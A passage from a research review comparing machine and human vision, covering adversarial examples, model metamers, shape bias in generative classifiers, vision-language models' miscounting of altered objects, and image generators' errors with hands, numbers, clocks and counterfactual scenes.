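Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these images fool networks by altering features that really do predict labels but that people don't notice. Many researchers had regarded the images as exposing flaws in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst alteration allowed, and non-robust if a small alteration can reverse it. In their view, images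 contain many useful but non-robust features.

Their main experiment tests this directly:

1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose another label at random, for example "cat".
2. Alter the photograph slightly until a trained classifier labels it "cat".
3. Store it with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog to any person.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test the network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

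The new training set looks mislabelled to people, so a network that learned only from what people see in it should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The faint alterations must have contained something that also distinguishes real cats from real dogs.

The experiment shows that some adversarial examples work through predictive features, but it doesn't show that all of them do. Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 by constructing alterations that fool a classifier but teach a new network nothing useful about ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li and colleagues found that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness for networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of an image. One mark of an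 abstraction is that it is useful for more than one task, and this result suggests that non-robust features lack it.

People are somewhat sensitive to the alterations. Firestone and Zhou found above-chance agreement, which suggests this, but Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed such results and found that the agreement was weak and depended heavily on which images and labels the experimenters chose.

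In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two versions of an ordinary photograph that contained no cat. They had altered one version to make a network label it "cat", and they asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the altered version slightly more often than chance, even with no time limit and with pixel changes of at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. People therefore have some sensitivity to the same features as the network. But the alteration changes the network's label and only slightly shifts people's forced choices, so the difference lies largely in how much weight each gives to those features.

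### Model metamers

Model metamers are pictures that look different to people but the same to a network, the reverse of adversarial examples. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made them by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the picture produced nearly the same activity as a photograph at a chosen layer of the network. Later layers build on that layer's output, so the network gives both pictures the same label.

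Metamers are images generated to produce nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen layer of a network. People could usually recognise metamers matched at an early layer, but those matched only at a late layer often looked like noise or meaningless patterns. By the late layers, the networks had therefore discarded much of the information people need to recognise an object.

Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, so much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Training on adversarial examples made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less reliably than the networks did. A program has to search for these pictures, and a camera would almost never produce them, so they are evidence about how a network represents objects but not about how often it will fail in use.

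### How an image generator becomes a classifier

All the networks described so far learned to analyse images. A text-to-image model learns to produce them, and producing grass isn't enough when the prompt asks for a cow. Researchers have therefore asked whether such models learn features closer to those people use.

To classify a picture with a diffusion model, a program follows these steps:

1. Add random noise to the picture.
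2. Have the model remove the noise once for each possible label, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog".
3. Measure the squared difference between each reconstruction and the original picture.
4. Repeat with different amounts of noise, average the differences and choose the label with the smallest average.

The method follows from Bayes' rule. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, the most probable label for a picture *x* is the label *y* that gives the picture the highest probability, p(x | y). A diffusion model can't calculate that probability exactly, but a smaller reconstruction error corresponds to a higher estimate of it. The procedure is slow because the model has to reconstruct the picture for every label.

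*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* applied it to two diffusion models, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and also tested Parti, which builds a picture piece by piece and can calculate the probability directly. The table compares all three models with people and ordinary classifiers on the 17 sets of altered images from 2021. OpenCLIP is a freely available version of CLIP.

| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
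|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

All three generators reached a human level of shape bias, which no ordinary classifier had done. Imagen's lead over CLIP is partly due to the prompts. CLIP scored 57% with an average over 80 prompts but 80% with the single prompt that the generators used, so it is fairer to compare Imagen's 99% with CLIP's 80%.

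The generators also handled some visual illusions as people do. Given the drawing that people can see as a rabbit or a duck, Imagen drew a rabbit facing right when prompted for a rabbit and a duck facing left when prompted for a duck. But all three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated pictures, and they had trouble drawing rotated objects.

### Noise, blur and coarse features

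The high shape bias might come from noise rather than from learning to generate images. Noise hides fine texture before it hides large shapes, so a network that has to work with noisy pictures will learn to rely on coarse features. To test this, *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* trained and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on photographs with the same kind of noise added. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its accuracy fell. Its κ with people also fell, from 0.21 to 0.18, so its errors did not become more like people's.

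Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, offer a simpler explanation for Imagen's results. The program that turns Imagen into a classifier first shrinks each picture to 64×64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. Wolff and colleagues blurred the test pictures for OpenCLIP without changing the network. OpenCLIP's shape bias rose from 60% to 96%, and its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, higher than Imagen's. Shrinking the pictures to 64×64 pixels and enlarging them again gave a κ of 0.35.

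Blurring may work because the people in these experiments saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. At such short exposures, human vision picks up little fine detail, so the blur gives the network roughly the information that people had. This fits Firestone's advice to give machines human limits. Wolff and colleagues tuned the blur on the same benchmark they used to report the result, which could have inflated it. But a filter based on older measurements of human vision gave a κ of 0.365, so the tuning made little difference.

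This explanation fits Imagen better than the other generators. Stable Diffusion received pictures of 512×512 pixels and Parti 256×256, and both still had a shape bias above 90%. Parti also does not remove noise. Something else must contribute to their shape bias, perhaps the generative objective or the training data. But their κ with people was no higher than OpenCLIP's without blur, so they offer little support for the idea that generators make errors more like people's.

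### Does learning to generate give better abstractions?

Generators and classifiers usually differ in architecture, size and training data as well as in what they learn to do. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept everything else the same. They used the fact that one set of label scores can serve two purposes. Softmax turns the scores into label probabilities, and the sum it divides by can serve as a measure of how plausible the image is. Training then maximises a mixture:

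(1 − α) × log p(y | x) + α × log p(x)

With α at 0, the network learns only to label images. With α at 1, it learns only which images are plausible. (In practice, training also rescales the second term so that both have a comparable influence.)

Shape bias rose steadily with α and reached about 70%, although neither the architecture nor the data changed. This is the best evidence that learning to generate images in itself favours shape. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that a patch of texture is often enough to choose a label, whereas an image is plausible only if its parts form a coherent whole.

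Across six comparisons, including error consistency and the image regions that people find informative, mixtures with α between about 0.3 and 0.8 matched people best, so more generation did not always bring the network closer to people. The poor results at α = 1 are partly unavoidable on tasks that involve naming objects, because that network never learns the labels. But the mixtures also did best at predicting how glossy a surface looks to people, a task that requires no labels.

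Few results cover abstractions other than shape. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tested whether models connect a colour with the right object. For example, a model may call a lemon purple when it is pictured beside an aubergine. A diffusion classifier was right on 21.2% of pictures with two objects, and the comparison model on 11.2%. The diffusion classifier was worse with a single object, at 77.6% compared with 95.8%. Both models largely stopped mixing up the colours when the fruit had unnatural ones, which suggests that much of the error came from learned associations between objects and their usual colours.

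Learning to generate images therefore seems to encourage networks to use overall shape, and perhaps helps them a little with attaching properties to objects. But networks can also learn to use overall shape without it, since none of those with the highest scores on the visual anagrams learned to generate images. These were versions of DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, another network trained to match images with text.

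## Why do vision-language models miscount what is in plain view?

The best models on the visual anagrams use the arrangement of an object's parts, but a network can do this without representing how many parts there are. Number is a separate abstraction, and VLMs often get it wrong even when the count is small and every part is visible, as when they answer that the three-legged chicken has two legs. There are three competing explanations for such errors. The vision encoder may lose the information about the extra leg before it reaches the language model. The model may have that information but answer "two" because chickens normally have two legs. Or it may have no concept of number that it can apply to a picture, so it can only give the usual number.

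### Altered animals, logos, flags and boards

The chicken comes from VLMBias, a benchmark in which Vo and colleagues altered seven kinds of pictures. Image generators created and altered the realistic pictures of animals and logos, and programs drew the rest. The benchmark has 1,392 images, counting each picture at three sizes. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Many earlier tests put the expected answer into the question, so the wording could have misled the model.

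The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Their perfect score on the unaltered pictures shows that they knew the usual numbers, but they could have achieved it without counting, because the usual number was the correct answer.

On the altered pictures, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched the wrong answer that Vo and colleagues had predicted from prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern.

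| Kind of picture | Alteration | Correct | Predicted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos on cars and shoes | An extra stripe, curve, ring or similar part | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% | 93.45% |
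| Optical illusions | Lines or shapes changed so that the usual answer is wrong | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |

The optical illusions inflate the average accuracy. They were yes-or-no questions, and half of the illusions were unaltered, so guessing would score 50%. Without them, the models were right about 11% of the time and gave the predicted wrong answer about 80% of the time.

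Unlike the other pictures, the patterned grids show nothing the models could have learned facts about in training. Each cell contains circles or tally marks, and the number rises steadily from the edge of the grid to the centre, except in one cell. Of the models' wrong answers for that cell, 56% fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. An expectation can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from facts learned in training.

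### Changing the answer without changing the parts

If poor eyesight caused most of these errors, they should persist when only the surroundings of the counted parts change. To test this, Vo and colleagues cut the relevant object out of its background in each realistic picture and redrew the flags, boards and grids so that they no longer looked like the originals. Average accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, to 38.14%, and the share of predicted wrong answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

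The models could evidently see many of the parts they had miscounted. Cutting out an object can also make it larger in the frame, which might help the encoder, but image size made little difference elsewhere in the benchmark. Weakening the expectation still did not make the models count reliably, and the share of other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%.

Some VLMs reason in written steps before they answer, and Vo and colleagues also compared accuracy with the number of steps. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning grew longer, then declined. The predicted wrong answer, the usual number, became steadily rarer, so other wrong numbers became more common as accuracy declined. Reasoning gives a model no new visual input, so the initial improvement suggests that the models already had some of the visual information. The decline is harder to interpret, because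 the length of reasoning was not fixed and the models may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures.

When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above each picture, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped shoe, the models' accuracy fell by 4.49 points, even though the caption covered no part of the picture.

In ChatGPT, o4-mini could run programs to crop and enlarge a picture, but this did not always help. It used these tools on about 30% of the questions and answered 51.59% of those correctly, compared with 25.08% overall. On the questions about animals, however, it was right only 8.33% of the time even with the tools.

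Poor perception explains one of the experiments as well as prior knowledge does. Vo and colleagues showed models each altered animal beside the original and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" only 11.76% of the time. A model that could not detect the extra leg would also have answered "yes", so this result shows how persistent the error is but not what causes it.

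### Newer models and newer pictures

Later models do better on VLMBias. GPT-5 scored 30.72%, and *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Gemini score may include the benchmark's yes/no questions, which the GPT-5 score leaves out, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Lan and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and they propose a way to keep making new ones:

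1. A language model turns a written description of the test into specifications for individual pictures, for example a chair with five legs.
2. Image generators make and edit the pictures.
3. Gemini 3.5 Flash answers the questions, and a program discards every item it gets right.
4. People check the remaining items, correct the answers and repair faulty parts of the pictures.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.3% on the resulting benchmark, SABRE-Prior. The procedure kept only items the model had failed, so the score is not evidence that the model got worse. The score also averages four tests, only one of which involves counting. The others cover unexpected objects in familiar scenes, objects made of the wrong material, and questions that cannot be answered from the picture, such as what a closed box contains.

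On the 100 counting questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 26%, perhaps because some items changed during the human check. The five models not used in the selection, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 14% and 20%, so the pictures are hard for other models too. But pictures that one VLM miscounts are likely to be harder than average for others, so these scores do not show how often the models miscount in general. The prompt also asked for only the count and limited most models to 8–16 tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room to reason in the answer.

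Edited photographs of real objects gave a similar result, with Gemini 3.5 Flash counting correctly in 6 of 20. The errors are therefore probably not specific to generated images, although 20 photographs is a small sample.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate of how common the error is. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and a counterfactual one that shows an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. People checked every pair for quality, but nobody chose pictures based on whether a model had failed on them. The pairs cover 379 subjects, from insects to cottages, and most of the counts are small, so that the difficulty of counting many things does not obscure the effect of prior knowledge.

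Sixteen VLMs chose among four numbers for each picture. They averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores are based on majority votes among 25 people who had passed a counting test, so an average individual would probably score somewhat lower, but hardly low enough to close the gap.

The errors were again systematic. Three of the four options were wrong, so random errors would have been the usual number a third of the time. The models picked it in 77% of their errors. When they had to write the number themselves, they were right 46.8% of the time and gave the usual number 39.3% of the time.

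Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off by default. When they turned it on for four open models, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 3.8 points on average. They ran each model only once and did not test the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, this way. For the open models, at least, answering without reasoning explains only a small part of the problem.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures also does not predict accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the altered ones. Of the six models that Alzahrani and colleagues report in detail, the open model Gemma-4-31B scored highest on the altered pictures, at 64.6%.

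The evidence on model size is mixed. Vo and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model in each of two open families, and the larger one gave the predicted wrong answer more often. They suggest that a model with more knowledge has more to override. In CounterCount, larger models within a family usually did better, except in the Gemma-3 family. The families differ between the two studies, so size alone probably does not determine whether larger models do better or worse.

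### Does the extra leg reach the language model?

The most direct evidence about the encoder is still that a classifier could detect the fifth leg from the encoder's output when the full model, LLaVA-OneVision, could not. Vo and colleagues also trained classifiers on later stages of the same model and found that most of the information was still present just before the answer. Classifier accuracy was 95.26% at the encoder's output, 91.24% after the model had converted that output into a form its language model could use, and 89.08% at the language model's last layer. Yet the full model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

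Models also give the usual number more often when parts have been removed from a picture than when parts have been added. In CounterCount, they did so for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed, but for only 22–36% of those with parts added. An encoder that loses details should cause the reverse. It might miss a fifth leg, which would make the animal look normal, but it could not restore a leg that had been removed. Models probably count the missing leg because they know how many legs the animal usually has.

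Loss of detail may still contribute when the parts are small or thin. The models in VLMBias were right on 17.57% of the shoe logos but only 0.44% of the car logos, which usually take up less of the picture. In CounterCount, accuracy was lowest on insects and other crawling creatures, at 20%, and highest on houses, at 82%. Insects' legs are thin but also numerous, so the low accuracy could come from loss of detail, difficulty with larger counts, or both.

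If the detail reaches the language model, the model may still give it too little weight. Attention determines how much each part of the picture contributes to the answer. Alzahrani and colleagues compared right and wrong answers in two models. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, it had given the altered parts about a third more attention (35.2%) than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was about a fifth (19.6%).

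To test whether attention affects the answer, Alzahrani and colleagues increased the attention to chosen positions in 5–10% of the model's attention heads, the units that calculate attention. Each head gives every position a score, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Adding ln(α) to a position's score multiplies its weight by α before softmax turns the weights into shares. If the extra legs receive 10% of the attention and α is 3, their share becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. In some versions, the researchers also removed all attention to the rest of the picture.

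Accuracy rose in all 14 open models, but only by 3.3 points on average. Each model's score is the best of 12 settings tried on the same pictures, so even this gain is an upper estimate. Low attention to the counted parts therefore explains at most a small part of the miscounting.

Making the subject harder to recognise helped about as much. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the counted parts, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", had almost no effect, so the image of a parrot is apparently enough to prompt the answer "two".

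That seems to conflict with an experiment by Vo and colleagues, in which naming the subject in the question lowered two models' average accuracy by 4.75 points. But more than half of that drop came from the chess and xiangqi boards. Naming the animals made no difference in this experiment either, although accuracy on them was already close to zero.

### Can the models count when the prior is out of the way?

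Prior knowledge does not fully explain LLaVA-OneVision's miscounting, because the model also counts poorly when there is no usual number to recall. Vo and colleagues showed it pictures of four or five plain rectangles, and it was right only 65.52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on its last layer was right every time, so the visual information is present, but the language model does not reliably turn it into a number. When the researchers cropped the pictures of animals to the legs, the model gave the usual answer less often, but its accuracy fell from 49.71% to 41.95%.

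It is a very small model, however, and larger ones can sometimes count well. GPT-5 was right on 84.72% of the altered chess and xiangqi boards but only 4.76% of the altered animals. A model that can count the pieces on a board should be able to count to five. The boards are easier to see because they are clean drawings with well-separated pieces, but the contrast suggests that GPT-5 has a usable way of counting that it doesn't apply to animals.

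CounterCount also suggests that models often skip counting on familiar pictures. On the altered pictures, accuracy was 69% when the correct answer was two and 20% when it was seven or more. On the ordinary pictures, accuracy did not fall as the correct answer rose. A model that counted in both cases should have had trouble with large numbers in both.

Telling a model to count carefully helps only a little. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some pictures were altered and told them to count only what was visible, average accuracy rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. In VLMBias, telling models not to assume anything from prior knowledge raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to check their answers again raised it by 2.70.

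Examples in the prompt can have a larger effect. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini one normal animal and one five-legged animal, each labeled with its correct number of legs, before asking about a new one. In a stronger version, they also told the models that the labels had been verified and hinted that the new animal had an unusual number of legs.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 correct | GPT-4.1 usual number | o4-mini correct | o4-mini usual number |
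|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 9.52% | 79.67% | 0.18% | 97.25% |
| Two examples | 25.27% | 70.70% | 1.84% | 80.51% |
| Two examples, verified labels and hint | 60.81% | 30.40% | 8.30% | 13.04% |

GPT-4.1 may have improved by copying "five" from the unusual example, which is a simpler explanation than a concept of number that the prior had been overriding. About three-quarters of the test animals also had five legs, so a model that followed the hint and copied the example would score about 75% without counting. The 25.27% without the hint is better evidence of counting, though copying could account for some of that too.

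With the hint, o4-mini gave the usual number only 13.04% of the time, but more than 90% of its answers were still wrong. Some of its responses included doubts about whether the examples were labeled correctly. Prior knowledge explains why the model first answered "four", but not why it still failed to find the right number once it stopped giving that answer.

Some VLMs learn to count by pointing, which means giving the coordinates of each item before stating the total. Molmo-72B, an open model trained this way, was right on 48.90% of the altered animals overall and on 90.11% when it pointed. It was not required to point, so the pictures where it did may have been easier. It also pointed more often when the question began "Count the legs" than "How many legs".

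Moondream-2B, a much smaller model, scored 74.36% on the animals when it only had to list the coordinates of each leg and a program did the counting. This shows that even a small network can pick out the extra legs in these pictures.

A prompt alone does not produce the same result. When Vo and colleagues told the five original models to locate each leg and count the legs one by one, average accuracy on the animals rose from 2.12% to 2.80%. Prior knowledge best explains which wrong number those models give. But the small gain from this instruction, and the new errors that appear when the prior weakens, suggest that the models also lack a reliable way to count the separate parts of a picture.

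## What do image generators still get wrong?

VLMs often miscount parts that are already in a picture. An image generator has to produce the right number of parts itself, with the right shapes, positions and connections, so its errors give us another way to test for the same abstractions. The best generators now make some well-known mistakes much less often, but other errors persist.

### Hands and short text

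For years, malformed hands were a common sign that a picture came from a generator. *ArtifactLens* (2026) uses five collections of labelled faults in generated images, and hand faults are the most common type in all five. In October 2025, *HandEval* (2025) still described extra and missing fingers as frequent even in the most advanced models. By July 2026, the journalist Paulo Vargas had tried image generators from Meta, Google and OpenAI and found that the obvious failures were fading (*AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers*, 2026).

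The change in leading commercial products therefore seems to have happened between late 2025 and mid-2026. These dates are approximate because they come from researchers' descriptions and one journalist's trial, not from repeated measurements with the same prompts. Hands remain a problem for other models. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) shows that models without special training on anatomy still draw hands with extra or missing fingers.

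In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), 23 people looked for defects in 600 pictures by Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. Of the pictures that most participants considered free of defects, 18 showed people or hands and 136 showed objects or scenes. But the participants also counted an unrealistic, computer-generated look as a defect, so errors in anatomy explain only part of this difference.

Image generators have also become better at rendering short text. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four commercial systems on a description of a car-shaped mailbox with the address "1118 PRINTERY RD.", and all four wrote the address correctly. Across all 48 difficult prompts, garbled text was frequent mainly in the two weaker systems, Ideogram 3.0 and Hunyuan 3.0.

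Almost every hand in a generator's training photographs has five fingers, so the generator can draw hands correctly by reproducing their usual shape. Improvement at drawing hands therefore doesn't show that it can control the number of fingers. A better test is to ask for a specific number of objects whose number normally varies from picture to picture.

### Number

Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) built such a test, *NumBench*, which asks for between 1 and 100 objects from 1,600 categories. Some prompts ask for one kind of object and others for two. Three object detectors (networks that find and mark each object in a picture) then estimate how many there are. For one kind of object, the score is:

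score = max(0, 1 − |estimated number − requested number| / requested number)

A picture with 15 raccoons instead of 20 scores 0.75, so the score measures how close the count is to the number requested, not how often it is exactly right.

The test covers nine systems. Wadhwa and colleagues ran the full set of prompts on four of them: two open generators (SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev]) and two methods that other researchers designed to control the number or placement of objects. The table shows the scores for prompts with one kind of object.

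| System | 1–25 objects | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.553 | 0.360 | 0.222 | 0.076 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.560 | 0.367 | 0.231 | 0.081 |
| Bounded Attention (specialised) | 0.623 | 0.442 | 0.284 | 0.110 |
| CountGen (specialised) | 0.692 | 0.485 | 0.311 | 0.129 |

The five commercial systems, tested on a smaller set of prompts, followed the same pattern. The best scored below 0.75 for up to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 for more than 75. Some of these results are old, as the OpenAI pictures date from early 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3.

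The low scores for large numbers are weak evidence that generators lack a concept of number, because a picture may run out of room. In a simple model by Wadhwa and colleagues, a generator puts *n* objects at random into a picture with *M* places, and objects that land in the same place merge. The expected loss is about n(n − 1) / 2M objects. With 200 places, a picture of 10 objects loses about 0.2 on average, and a picture of 40 loses nearly 4. Asking for a grid should reduce these collisions, and prompts for a grid did score higher (0.45 on average) than prompts for a natural scene (0.31) or a random arrangement (0.32). Wadhwa and colleagues caution that this does not prove that crowding causes the errors.

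Large numbers are also hard to check. Three people counted the objects in a sample of the pictures, and their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for up to 25 objects but 0.33 for more than 75. Small numbers are therefore better evidence, and generators make mistakes with those too. On 243 everyday prompts that asked for fewer than ten objects, no system scored above 0.67.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators could draw exact numbers of objects in pictures for teaching arithmetic. For "6 + 7 = 13", a generator might have to draw six red apples and seven green ones. The best of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, drew the right number in every group in 27.0% of its pictures, though OpenAI has since released several successors. Several of the stronger models got around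 50% of pictures fully correct with one to five objects, but 20–25% with six to ten. A simple program that placed ready-made icons according to a written specification was right 98.3% of the time, because the task is easy for a system that has the number as an explicit variable and uses it to place each object.

### Thirteen eggs

In November 2026, a request for 13 eggs became a popular test in China. It began with the chatbot Doubao, which drew 9, 11, 12, 14, 17 or 18 eggs and was still wrong after more than ten corrections, according to the *World Journal* in *哪家AI能？畫不出13顆雞蛋*. Another user then tried nine models, and only four drew 13 eggs at the first attempt, as *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) reports in *AI集体翻车！“13个鸡蛋”为啥就那么难画？*

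These trials were informal and used few pictures. Wang Jinqiao, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a broader estimate in an interview for China National Radio's *“AI画不对13个鸡蛋”冲上热搜 大模型还需要补哪些短板* (2026). He said that mainstream generators asked for more than ten similar objects are accurate on the first attempt 30–50% of the time, citing public tests that he did not name.

The reports give two explanations for why 13 is hard, but neither fits Doubao's errors well. One is that egg boxes usually hold 12, 16 or 30 eggs, so a generator has seen few pictures of 13. The other is that 13 is prime, so 13 eggs can't fill a box with several equal rows. But Doubao was also wrong when the user asked for eggs scattered on a kitchen table, and two of the numbers it drew, 11 and 17, are prime. Its wrong answers also varied widely, whereas VLMs nearly always gave the usual number of legs for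 altered animals. This variation points to poor control over number more than to a strong bias toward 12.

*Science and Technology Daily* advises users to ask for eggs in three rows of five, four and four. This may help, but the user then does part of the counting.

### Automatic judges of counts

Counting the objects in thousands of pictures by hand is slow, so benchmarks usually leave it to an object detector or a VLM. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such judges are in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*. They checked by hand 6,240 pictures from two generators, Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. The prompts asked for two to six objects or parts, such as chairs, the drawers of a dresser or the leaflets of a clover. VLMs then judged 2,280 of the pictures.

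Human judgements showed a clear difference between the two generators, but every VLM understated it by 7.5 to 25 percentage points, however the researchers worded the question. When they added a third generator, Z-Image, all four judging methods they tried reversed the human ranking of Z-Image and FLUX.2-dev. More capable commercial VLMs did not solve the problem. GPT-5.5 gave the right number for only 59.92% of the clover pictures that people considered countable.

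Some pictures have no clear count, for example because two drawers have merged. People rejected 84% of FLUX.2-dev's traffic-light pictures for reasons like this. A judge that can only answer with a number has to accept such pictures, which favours generators that draw malformed objects. But the clover results show that VLMs also miscount well-formed parts, much as they miscount animals' legs. A VLM judge may therefore have the same counting weakness it is supposed to detect in generators.

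Automatic judges can be inconsistent about text as well. On the mailbox prompt, the VLM judge used by Abdoli and colleagues gave FLUX.2 ten points because its sign had exactly the right address, then deducted six for garbled letters in the same address.

Detectors can be reliable on simpler pictures. In the arithmetic study, agreement between the automatic verdicts and people's was 0.96. For NumBench, Wadhwa and colleagues combined three detectors because using any one alone changed the overall score by at least 0.10. The steep decline in scores from small to large numbers is therefore believable, but the 0.007 difference between SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev] is too small to rank them.

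### Clocks at ten past ten

A generator has to turn a requested time into angles for the two hands of a clock. Clocks in advertisements usually show 10:10, and generated clocks usually do too. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested how hard it is to change this, using prompts for three identical clocks in a row. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures from 52 models.

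Cazzaniga then asked the 20 most recent models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. He gave the times in digits or described where each hand should point, for example "exactly at the 7". In the last version, for the 18 models that accepted images as input, he added a plain drawing of three dials with the hands in the right places.

| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
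| No time | n/a | 69% |
| Time in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Description and drawn dials | 75% | 2% |

The difference between digits and descriptions is small enough to be due to chance. A clock counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of the right position and the hour hand within 0.6 hours. With limits half as wide, the three results were 19%, 17% and 69%.

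The models differed sharply. With digits, 43% of the individual clocks were correct. If every clock had had the same chance of being correct, all three would have been correct in only 8% of the pictures, but they were correct in 34%, so the successes came largely from a few models. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT 2.5 drew every requested time correctly from text alone. Eleven of the 20 models produced no fully correct picture from digits, and three of those showed 10:10 on every clock, whether or not the prompt gave a time. The error is therefore common, but the best current generators no longer make it with these three times.

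In a preliminary trial, six pictures included the requested time as text, for example in a small date window, but still showed the hands at 10:10. The drawn dials helped because they supplied the angles directly. Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 got none of nine pictures right without them and all nine right with them. So it can draw hands in those positions, but a model can copy angles from a drawing without understanding how they relate to times. Some models also copied the drawing's plain style, which may have made the clocks easier to draw or read.

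AI models read the clocks in this study. The first two readers agreed on 96.0% of the clocks in the main test, but nobody checked whether they made the same mistakes. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), which proposes giving generators the angles as an explicit input, had three people read 140 generated clocks. Its results also show a strong bias in several models toward times near 10:10.

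A pattern like this can also come from software that rewrites the prompt before it reaches the image generator. *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* (IBTimes UK) describes a study of 4,800 pictures in which DALL-E 3 showed dairy farms as green pasture 94% of the time. GPT-4 had been rewriting short prompts, and some of the rewritten prompts described green fields. When the researchers suppressed the rewriting, 60% of the dairy pictures showed cows indoors. Cazzaniga could not see whether the platforms he used altered his prompts, so his results describe whole products and not just their image generators.

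### Cause in worlds with different laws

In a well-known story about reasoning from past experience, a turkey expects food whenever the farmer comes, because he has always brought some, until the day he comes to kill it. The story adapts an example by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote about a chicken. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* whether image generators also rely on what usually happens. Their benchmark has 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. Each has three levels, which for gravity might look like this:

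1. *Factual*: an apple comes loose from a branch, under the ordinary laws of nature.
2. *Explicit counterfactual*: gravity pulls upwards, and the loose apple rises into the sky.
3. *Implicit counterfactual*: gravity pulls upwards, and an apple comes loose. The generator has to work out that the apple should rise.

Two VLMs used a list of questions written for each prompt to score pictures from 14 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the scores from one of them, Gemini-3-Pro.

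| Model | Factual | Explicit counterfactual | Implicit counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

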